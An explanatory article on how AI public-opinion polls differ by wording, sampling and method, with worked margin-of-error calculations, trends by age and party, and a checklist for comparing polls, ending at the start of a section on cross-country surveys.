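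The order of the answers also matters. People who read a list tend to favour the first options, while people who hear it over the phone tend to favour the last ones, which they remember best. AP-NORC (2025) reverses the options for half of the sample in its regular question on whether the country is heading in the right or wrong direction. Some people in each half will still pick an option because of its position, but these effects largely cancel out, and the pollster can compare the halves to measure them.

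Pollsters can also leave out "don't know", which forces people without an opinion to skip the question or pick a side. Or they can leave a key term undefined. In a poll by The Argument, voters backed a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. Jain reports that the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said support depends on whether people imagine payments of $50,000 or $15,000. Demsas added that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time".

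### From 9% to 73% on human extinction

Poll results vary more on the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity than on most other subjects. The table lists five polls in order of the percentage each is known for.

| Poll | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024 | British adults | Write down the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
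| YouGov, 2023 | British adults | Pick up to three likely causes from a list | 17% picked AI or robots |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | US registered voters | Judge whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% called it likely |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | Rate their concern that AI might end the human race | 46% were concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Rate their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were concerned |

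The 9% measures what comes to mind without a prompt. Rethink Priorities gave 1,452 people three blank spaces to fill in. Climate change came first, with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity could still leave it out because three other dangers seem more likely. The share of Britons who believe AI could cause extinction may therefore be much higher than 9%.

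When YouGov gave people a list, 17% chose AI, compared with 9% who wrote it down in the other poll. The list's effect was probably larger than that difference, because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the other poll named three. AI therefore made up about 8.5% of the answers picked from the list (17 out of 200 per 100 people) and about 3% of those people wrote themselves (9 out of 300). Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than wrote it down (58%).

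Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, both of which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. Only the first explanation supports the idea that polls create concern, because in the second people were already concerned.

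Limiting people to three answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suggests this may be because fewer of them named climate change, which left room for another answer.

These two polls are the fairest comparison in the table because both are British and only about a year apart. That year is unlikely to explain the gap. If more news about AI had made people more worried, the later figure should be higher, but it is lower.

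The three American polls measure other things. The Argument asked voters what they thought would happen. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were. Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" can mean at least three things: how probable people think extinction is, how terrible they think it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A calm person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly say she is very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad.

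Quinnipiac's wording also made it easier to say yes. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. A nuclear crisis, for example, threatens human survival even if everyone lives through it. Even with the easier wording, only 38% were very concerned.

The polls differ in timing and sample as well as wording. Quinnipiac phoned people in 2026, after months of news about rogue AI agents, while YouGov questioned an online panel in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Americans may well have become more worried in between. The Argument polled only registered voters. These results don't show how much of the gap between 46% and 73% comes from wording, how much from the sample and how much from a real change in opinion.

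Another YouGov result suggests that wording or method accounts for a good part of it. In 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology, of any kind, would cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and the rest gave no opinion. AI is a technology, so if the wording made no difference, at least as many people should be concerned about any technology as about AI alone. Instead, the 41% is 32 points below Quinnipiac's figure for AI from the same year. Events between the two polls could explain that gap only if they had alarmed almost a third of the country. More likely, people who hear "a technology" don't immediately think of AI, and more people will say that something might threaten humanity than that it will end it.

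Readers who ignore how questions are worded can find trends in opposite directions. Elsey and Moss report that in 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. A reader who compared this with The Argument's 27% could conclude that fear of extinction had fallen by 17 points in three years, while one who compared the two figures for concern could conclude that concern had risen by 27 points.

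Answers also depend on the time frame and the labels on the answer scale. The 44% were answering a question with no deadline, so they may have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years that same spring, and the share who rated extinction at least moderately likely on its scale was half as large.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Questions about the pace of AI development make a better test, because several pollsters asked them within a few months of each other. When AP-NORC asked Americans in late September 2026 whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, but also let people say they were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds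 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in early May and again three weeks later.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

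The two YouGov polls suggest how much "not sure" answers can matter. The first poll's results add up to 100%, so YouGov either didn't offer that answer or left out the people who gave it. In the second, 12% are missing from the published answers, presumably because they were not sure. "Too fast" fell from 71% in the first poll to 65% in the second, and "about right" fell from 27% to 22%. Opinion probably didn't change that much in three weeks. If 12% of each group in the first poll had said they were not sure instead, the results would have been close to the second poll's, at 62% and 24%.

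Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people saying "too fast" (63% and 64%), but this is partly a coincidence. Only 84% of Pew's respondents chose one of the three speeds, compared with 99% of AP-NORC's. Among those who chose, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too fast", compared with 65% of AP-NORC's. Either most of the people who told Pew they weren't sure would have said "about right" if forced to choose, or opinion differed between February and September. A journalist who compared only the headline figures would miss this possible change.

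That September, Quinnipiac asked people to choose from four options for what American AI companies should do, rather than to judge the current speed. Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some of the 77% must have thought the speed was about right, or had no view of it, and still chose a more cautious course when offered one. Quinnipiac's first option also gave a reason, that someone needs to evaluate the systems' safety, which makes it sound like common sense. AP-NORC gave no reason for any answer. But the polls also used different samples and methods,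 which could explain several of the 13 points.

CBS News summarized its poll from the same month by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results fit that summary, because the largest group chose to slow down, but they would also fit a headline saying that three in ten Americans want AI companies to stop. Advocates on either side could accurately cite whichever description suits them.

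Support for stopping AI seems to depend heavily on whether people can choose something milder. When the Future of Life Institute asked only about an immediate pause in 2025, 64% supported it. Quinnipiac's first option also amounts to a pause until companies show that their systems are safe, but only 30% chose it when they could choose a slowdown instead. Many people who support a pause probably do so because they want more caution and a pause is the only cautious option. The two polls are a year apart and define safety differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap.

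Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Giving a reason for each side is fairer than giving one for only one side. But the question had no option for people who think the present pace is fine, and someone who wants speed for medical research may not want to choose an option about China.

Questions about speed can also measure expectations rather than approval. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how the pace of AI compared with what people had expected, and 51% said it was advancing faster, 38% as fast as expected and 8% not as fast. Someone enthusiastic about AI could also answer "faster than expected".

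### Three versions of a pause

Comparing polls by different firms cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the samples differ too. Elsey and Moss came closer to doing so in April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. YouGov had asked Americans about such a pause in three ways, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against.

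Elsey and Moss suspected that YouGov's wording encouraged people to agree. In one version, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss instead wrote that "some" had, and briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. In their poll of 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with about 74% in the YouGov version where 60% were in favour and 21% against.

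Elsey and Moss think their more neutral wording may explain the drop. But that YouGov version also included a short case against a pause, and its level of support was between those of YouGov's other two versions, so the counterargument seems to have made little difference there. Elsey and Moss also recruited their respondents from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and this difference in samples may matter as much as the wording.

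Another of Elsey and Moss's results makes this more plausible. They asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, using almost the same words as a Monmouth University poll from that January. Monmouth had found 55% in favour and 41% against, but they found 70% and 21%. This 15-point difference in support is larger than any difference between the versions of the pause question, which were at most 10 points apart.

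These results show that when two polls are worded differently, a ten-point gap between them needn't come from the wording. But the results are from 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot or heard of AI agents, so wording might sway people more or less easily now.

### An experiment with human-like language

Researchers can test the effect of wording by assigning it at random. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, did this with articles about AI instead of poll questions. Critics often complain that journalists and companies mislead the public by describing AI as if it were a person. If the critics are right, people who read that a program "thinks" should have different opinions afterward from people who read that it calculates.

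Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific and asked them questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages on the subject. The results cover the 815 who passed a reading test. Some read about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of the articles described AI in human-like terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

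The researchers measured the effect of human-like language like this:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

Subtracting the second change removes any effect common to both groups, such as that of spending half an hour thinking about AI. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions, including the fear of losing control of AI. The evidence was unclear for the other opinion, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the result for loss of control was also unclear.

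A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the articles had an effect than if they had none. It was about 147,000 for opinions of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing.

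The evidence was too weak to show whether the articles changed people's opinions about loss of control. The researchers measured these opinions with statements such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. One might expect a text about catastrophe to affect this belief most, but many readers may have already held it, or 97 people may have been too few to detect a change.

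The result for safety testing is also less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones. If the later questions drew more pessimistic answers because of how they were written, the articles would appear to have lowered people's confidence. The result for AI's effect on society does not have this problem, because people answered the same question twice.

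The experiment fits Zaller's theory quite well. An article about catastrophe gives readers new worries that come to mind when they answer, while an article that says "think" instead of "calculate" gives them hardly any. The results suggest that pollsters should worry more about which dangers they mention than about human-like verbs. But a word in a poll question may have more influence than the same word deep in an article, because people answer right after reading it. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could also build up over years of reading.

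### Does the direction hold?

Defenders of the polls can grant all this and reply that wording changes the size of a majority but rarely which side has it. The questions about pace support this view. Americans who said AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who said it was moving too slowly by at least eight to one in every poll in the table, whether or not it offered a "not sure" option. In 2023, more people supported a pause than opposed it in all four versions of the question, and Elsey and Moss found the same in every demographic group they examined.

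The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) makes a similar case for regulation. Voters in its June poll preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and the option of no regulation always lost. People answering in haste might agree with a single proposal out of politeness, but politeness can't explain why they prefer it to several others. The institute is an advocacy group and had an interest in choosing alternatives that would lose, but Quinnipiac, which has no such interest, found even more lopsided support for independent standards.

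People also distinguish between dangers rather than saying they are "concerned" every time. In the YouGov survey about technology, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice the share concerned that a technology would end the human race.

But the direction does sometimes change, so that Americans look pessimistic about AI in one poll and optimistic in another. In early 2023, Monmouth asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 41% said more harm, 9% more good and 46% equal amounts of both. About two months later, Elsey and Moss found that 31% expected more harm, 48% more good and 19% an even balance.

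Elsey and Moss suggest that Monmouth may have frightened people by describing AI as "computers that can think for themselves". The experiment by Hou and colleagues makes this explanation a little less likely, since human-like language hardly affected people's opinions. But Monmouth's phrase also suggests machines that nobody controls. The answer options probably mattered too. Elsey and Moss offered several degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly to one side didn't have to choose between a strong answer and a neutral one. They had expected more people to choose the middle of the longer scale, but far fewer did than in Monmouth's poll.

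Opinion on whether AI does more harm than good may have been especially easy to sway in 2023, because so few people had experience with it. Quinnipiac's results from 2026 are steadier. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. This suggests that opinion was stable but doesn't prove it, because Quinnipiac asked the same question both times, and any bias from the wording would have affected both results in the same way.

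Poll results on extinction depend on whether the question is about concern or likelihood. Most Americans are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but only a minority of voters call extinction likely. As Dreksler and colleagues warn, results in this field depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when.

The direction of the answers seems to hold best for policies that ask for caution, perhaps because almost anyone can support them. An enthusiast who expects AI to cure diseases has no reason to oppose safety standards, so she would give the same answer whether she was thinking of her hopes or her worries. Naming a drawback makes the question harder, but large majorities still chose caution when Quinnipiac mentioned slower development and when Fox News mentioned China. Many people don't care much about those drawbacks. In AP-NORC's September poll,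 about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control a highly important aim for the government, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A majority might shrink faster if caution meant something people would notice themselves, such as a higher bill or the loss of a chatbot they use every day.

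## Sampling, error and whether concern is rising

Two polls that ask the same question can get different results because they reach different people. Statisticians can calculate how big a gap chance is likely to produce. This settles only some of the arguments about whether Americans are becoming more worried about AI, because polls also have errors that don't come from chance.

### The margin of error

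If a pollster selects *n* people at random and a share *p* of them give a certain answer, the margin of sampling error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far estimates from samples of this size typically fall from the true share. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Deff is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the poll's variance. It equals 1 for a simple random sample without weights.

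Labow gives a margin of 2.9 points for AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults. Pollsters normally quote the margin for an answer that half the sample gives, because p(1 − p) is largest there. With a design effect of 1, the formula gives:

1.96 × √(0.25/2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The published margin is about 1.37 times as large as it would be for a simple random sample of the same size, so the design effect is about 1.37², or 1.9. The 2,140 interviews were therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. The margin is smaller for less evenly split answers, at 2.8 points for the 64% who said AI was developing too fast and 1.6 points for the 8% who said it was developing too slowly.

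Much of this loss of precision comes from unequal weights. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple approximation:

deff ≈ n × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)²

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and gives 500 of them a weight of 0.5 and the other 500 a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the design effect is 1.25 and the 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 800 equally weighted ones. Precision falls because the result depends heavily on which members of the second group happened to answer.

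Readers can check other polls with the same arithmetic. The table includes three general surveys not yet described: Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Questionnaire* (2026), a poll by HarrisX (2026), and YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025).

| Poll | People | Margin if deff = 1 | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
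| Echelon Insights, April 2026 | 2,012 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| YouGov, April 2025 | 1,100 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HarrisX, April–May 2026 | 2,569 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The Future of Life Institute published a margin of 2.2 points for its survey on advanced AI. That figure comes from the simple formula, with no design effect, although Bryson Gillette weighted the sample. HarrisX seems to have calculated its margin the same way. Weighting almost always reduces precision, so both margins are probably too small. With AP-NORC's design effect, the institute's margin would be about 3.0 points, the same as Echelon Insights gives for a sample of nearly the same size. The wider margin would not change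 the institute's main results, since 64% support for a pause is far above half either way. It would matter for judging a small change, such as a fall to 61% in a repeat survey.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes random selection. When people volunteer, as in most online panels, the margin measures how much results would vary between samples of similar volunteers. It doesn't account for any difference between volunteers and everyone else.

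Margins of error are also larger for subgroups. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which covers a July poll of 1,165 adults, gives 3.7 points for the whole sample, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. A seven-point difference among independents between two polls of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Pew's six surveys

To compare two separate samples, a reader needs the margin for the difference between them, which is larger than either poll's own:

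margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

Pew has the longest series on general concern about AI. Park gives the share of American adults, overall and by age, who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
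| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 may be due to chance. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 2025 survey, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives 1.8 for the latest one. The margin for the difference is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. Both percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, so the difference before rounding could be anywhere from one point to three. Pew draws each sample from the same panel, so some people probably answered in both years. Because people's opinions tend to be steady, this overlap would make the true margin for the change a little smaller.

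The rise from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer is far too large to be due to chance. Even if each survey had a margin of error of 2 points, the margin for the difference would be 2.8 points, a fifth of the 14-point rise. Pew interviewed 11,201 people in 2023, so the real margin was probably smaller.

Wording can't explain the jump either, because Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows identical wording in 2022 and 2023. The 2021 question was different. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained the term within the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT, then a new product, became widely known, and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. Most of the newly concerned seem to have had mixed feelings before, because the "equally concerned and excited" group shrank by ten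 points and the "more excited" group by five.

Pew changed its method after the jump. It ran its panel surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed a few people by telephone. In June 2026, by Park's count, 126 of the 3,488 respondents (3.6%) were interviewed by telephone. If all respondents were weighted equally, the telephone group would have to be about 28 points more concerned than everyone else to raise the total by one point.

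Pew's figures for all adults therefore show that concern about AI rose steeply in the first half of 2023 or shortly before, and was at the same higher level three years later. They don't support the broader claim that Americans are more and more worried.

### Younger adults up, older adults down

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The other two age groups changed by three points or less. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 is still six points higher than in 2021, so comparing only with that year can hide the recent fall.

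Among adults under 30, concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Park's methodology for the 2026 survey lists margins of error for men, women, party supporters and chatbot users, but not for age groups. The omission hardly matters here. Even if Pew had questioned only 100 people under 30 each time, with a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference would be 17 points, which is less than the 24-point rise.

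The latest rise, from 47% to 55%, is less certain. If each survey included 500 people under 30, which is plausible, the margin of error on the difference would be 7.6 points, and an eight-point rise would only just exceed it. The table also contains 20 year-to-year changes within age groups. Even if nobody had changed their mind, about one of the 20 would look significant at the 95% level, so a journalist who picked the most striking one might well be reporting chance.

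A second pollster also found that young adults' opinions of AI worsened in 2025 and again in 2026, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Some of this change comes from people entering and leaving the age group. Adults aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey, and people then in their late twenties have moved into the next group. This turnover replaced only about five-twelfths of the group. If concern among those who stayed were still 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to bring the total to 55%. It is much more likely that many young people changed their minds.

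### Other series

Other pollsters have also repeated their questions about AI. The table gives their results for all American adults.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
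| Annenberg: AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (summer 2026) |

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, more than sampling error would usually explain. The Quinnipiac University Poll gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for March, and the margin for the change would be 4.7 points if the earlier poll had the same margin. Over the same period, the share giving no opinion fell from 18% (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, which may be chance. The rise therefore does not mean that 11% of Americans went from hope to fear.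 Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, the share of all respondents expecting more harm fell to 53%, a change well within the margin of error.

The trend in the Bentley-Gallup series depends on the starting year. Semafor describes the latest result, 39% in 2026, as a rise from 31% the year before, after two years of improving attitudes toward AI. This is accurate, and the eight-point rise is probably not due to chance. But the 2023 figure was 40%, so comparing only the first and last surveys shows almost no change.

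The Annenberg Public Policy Center can measure change more precisely because it questioned mostly the same people twice. Of the 1,330 adults in its first 2026 survey, 1,241 also took part in the second. Comparing the two full samples puts the change in the share expecting a negative effect on the country between a fall of 7.2 points and a rise of 2.4. Comparing each person's two answers narrows the range to between a fall of 5.1 points and a rise of 2.3, because differences between the people in the two samples don't affect the result. The centre found no clear change either way. Over the same four months, opposition to local data centres grew by about 12 points, with a range of 9 to 16 when the centre compared each person's answers.

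Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in both late 2024 and the summer of 2026. But like Pew's total, this figure combines changes that cancel out. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Smaller poll series add little evidence on whether concern is rising. The Conway Daily Sun reports that the share of New Hampshire residents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country rose three points, to nearly two-thirds, between October 2025 and May 2026. A single state's poll would need several thousand respondents for a three-point rise to be good evidence of change.

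### Why the series disagree

These series can all be accurate, because each records a different kind of change. A man who was slightly hopeful about AI in 2025 and is slightly worried now might tell Pew both times that he is equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac doesn't offer a middle answer, so it would count him first among those expecting more good and then among those expecting more harm. A woman who was more concerned than excited in 2023 and has since become furious would give Pew the same answer as before, but she would add to the Rutgers figure for anger.

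People can also change their minds about one part of the subject. Someone who learns of plans for a data centre near his home may start to oppose data centres, perhaps because of electricity bills, without becoming more pessimistic about what AI will do to the country. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as one reason.

Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found a growing share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's polls, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in 11 months in Quinnipiac's (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Because the three pollsters used different wordings, time frames and methods, this is the best-supported recent trend in American concern about AI. Workers are less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's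 polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

As with the polls on extinction, comparing answers to two different questions cannot establish a trend. In March, Quinnipiac found that people who expected AI to do harm in their own daily lives outnumbered those who expected it to do good by 21 points. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April Fox News poll, voters who said AI hurts people's daily lives outnumbered those who said it helps by only five points. But Fox News polled only registered voters and asked about people's lives in general, not the respondent's own.

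### Errors that the margin leaves out

The margin of error doesn't account for the errors that arise when people selected for a poll decline to take part or answer dishonestly. Most people do decline, which is why Pew's overall response rate is only 3%. Park breaks this figure down for the June survey: 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the active members it selected completed the survey. AP-NORC reports an overall rate of 7.4% for its July poll.

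A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose 3% of people respond, and 52% of them are concerned about AI, compared with 48% of everyone else. The true figure is then about 48%, so the poll is nearly four points too high, more than twice Pew's stated margin of error. Weighting can correct some of this bias. Pew's weights include how often people use the internet and whether they volunteer, two traits that may distinguish people who join online panels.

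If the same kinds of people decline to take part every year, the error will be about the same each time and will mostly disappear when a reader subtracts one year's result from another's. A series from one pollster is therefore often a better guide to change than to the exact level of concern.

#### People who don't answer seriously

Some participants in opt-in surveys click through the questions to get paid. In a 2020 study, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Pew researchers estimated that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers, compared with 1% in panels recruited by mail. Most of the bogus respondents passed a standard attention check. They also tended to give positive answers whatever the question, so their answers did not cancel each other out.

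In 2022, Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said yes, though the true share is practically zero. Data this poor would seriously undermine the finding that young people have become more worried about AI, but Pew and Gallup both found that trend in randomly recruited panels.

Bogus answers distort small percentages most. Suppose 5% of a sample say yes to everything. If 64% of people truly hold an opinion, the poll will show about 66%, but if only 4% do, it will show about 9%, more than double the true share. So when a few per cent of people in an opt-in poll say they expect human extinction within ten years, we may learn little about how many people really do.

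Pollsters try to remove such respondents. AP-NORC deleted 83 interviews from its July poll because people had skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or given the same answer all the way down every grid of questions. Pew deleted two in June, after looking for people who left many questions blank or always picked the first or last answer. AP-NORC's stricter rules probably account for part of the difference. AIPI instead used attention-check results as one factor in its weighting.

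#### Programs that answer surveys

A newer problem for online polls, including polls about AI, is that AI can pose as human respondents. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that answers questionnaires as an invented person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

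So few responses would have been enough because those polls were nearly tied. Most questions about AI safety have a much larger majority. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 people, reducing support for a pause from 64% to 50% would have required adding about 560 false responses, all against it. Westwood showed what a program can do but did not show how many programs take part in real polls, so his experiment does not prove that published results are wrong.

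The danger is greater for trends in opt-in polls. If the number of automated respondents rises between two surveys, the results could change even if no person has changed their mind. This could in principle affect the rise in anger that Rutgers found, since its respondents came from an online marketplace for survey participants. But if the true share of angry people had stayed at 19%, a result of 30% would require automated respondents to make up about 14% of the 2026 sample and all of them to call themselves angry. A real increase in anger is the more likely explanation, though its exact size is uncertain.

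Panels that recruit by post are better protected because a program can't volunteer for them. A real member could still ask a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire, and Pew pays members $5 to $20 per survey, which gives them a reason to. A live telephone interview makes this harder.

#### Telephone and web

Telephone surveys introduce a different kind of error, because people are often more reluctant to admit to something embarrassing, or to be very negative, when talking to an interviewer than when alone with a screen. In a 2015 experiment, *From Telephone to the Web*, Pew randomly assigned members of its panel to answer the same 60 questions by phone or online. The answers differed by about five percentage points on average, though on some questions they hardly differed.

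Five points would be enough to explain many of the gaps between Quinnipiac's phone polls and the mostly online polls by AP-NORC and Pew. Some pollsters combine methods. Fox News (2026) conducts about 75% of its interviews by phone and the rest online with people it contacts by text message, while HarrisX interviewed 500 of its 2,569 respondents by phone. If such a pollster changes its mix of methods from one year to the next, that change may account for part of any trend.

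### What sponsors ask and publish

Organisations with an interest in AI's growth pay for polls, just as campaigners for strict limits do. The American Edge Project, a coalition that Facebook helped fund, has commissioned surveys on American technological leadership and competition with China. GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology, sponsors research on young people and AI with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation.

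A sponsor can get a result that helps its case just by choosing the subject, even if the question is unbiased and the sample is good. A group that wants strict rules can ask whether AI should stay under human control, and a group that opposes them can ask whether America should stay ahead of China. Many people will say yes to both. Each sponsor can then publish a true figure without having asked what people would give up for the thing they support.

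Sponsors can also ask many questions and publish only the results they like most. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a proposal, and small differences in wording and sampling typically move the result by about five points in either direction. A sponsor who tries 20 versions can expect the most favourable to show about 59% support. The margin of error on that result would be correct for one poll chosen in advance, but it doesn't account for the 19 unpublished versions.

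A result that goes against the sponsor's interests is more convincing, because the sponsor had a reason to leave it out. Gallup says its research with GSV Ventures and the Walton Family Foundation found that young adults had become more negative about AI even though they used it. The Future of Life Institute published the awkward finding that about half of AI workers supported unrestricted development. AIPI's 13-page list of questions and answers is more useful than a press release because it shows what people answered before they reached the question in the headline. Readers still can't tell whether the sponsor ran other polls and kept them private.

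### A checklist for comparing two polls

- Compare the full questions and answer options, including whether people could say "not sure" or choose a middle answer.
- Check that both polls cover the same population. Registered voters are not all adults.
- Find out how each pollster recruited people, and whether they answered by phone or online.
- Calculate the margin of the difference. If a published margin ignores the design effect, enlarge it by about a third.
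- For a subgroup, use the subgroup's own margin, and look for the same change in another pollster's results.
- Look at every earlier survey in the series, not just the last one.
- Find out who paid, and whether they published the whole questionnaire.

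## Comparing countries

Polls are hard to compare between countries because languages and habits of answering differ, and some populations are harder to reach than others. The differences in reported concern are often large, but part of each one may come from these problems rather than from differences in opinion.

### What the main surveys found

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew's surveys in 25 countries, not including China. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as its American panel, its usual question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy and lowest in South Korea, while excitement was highest in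 Israel and lowest in Canada.

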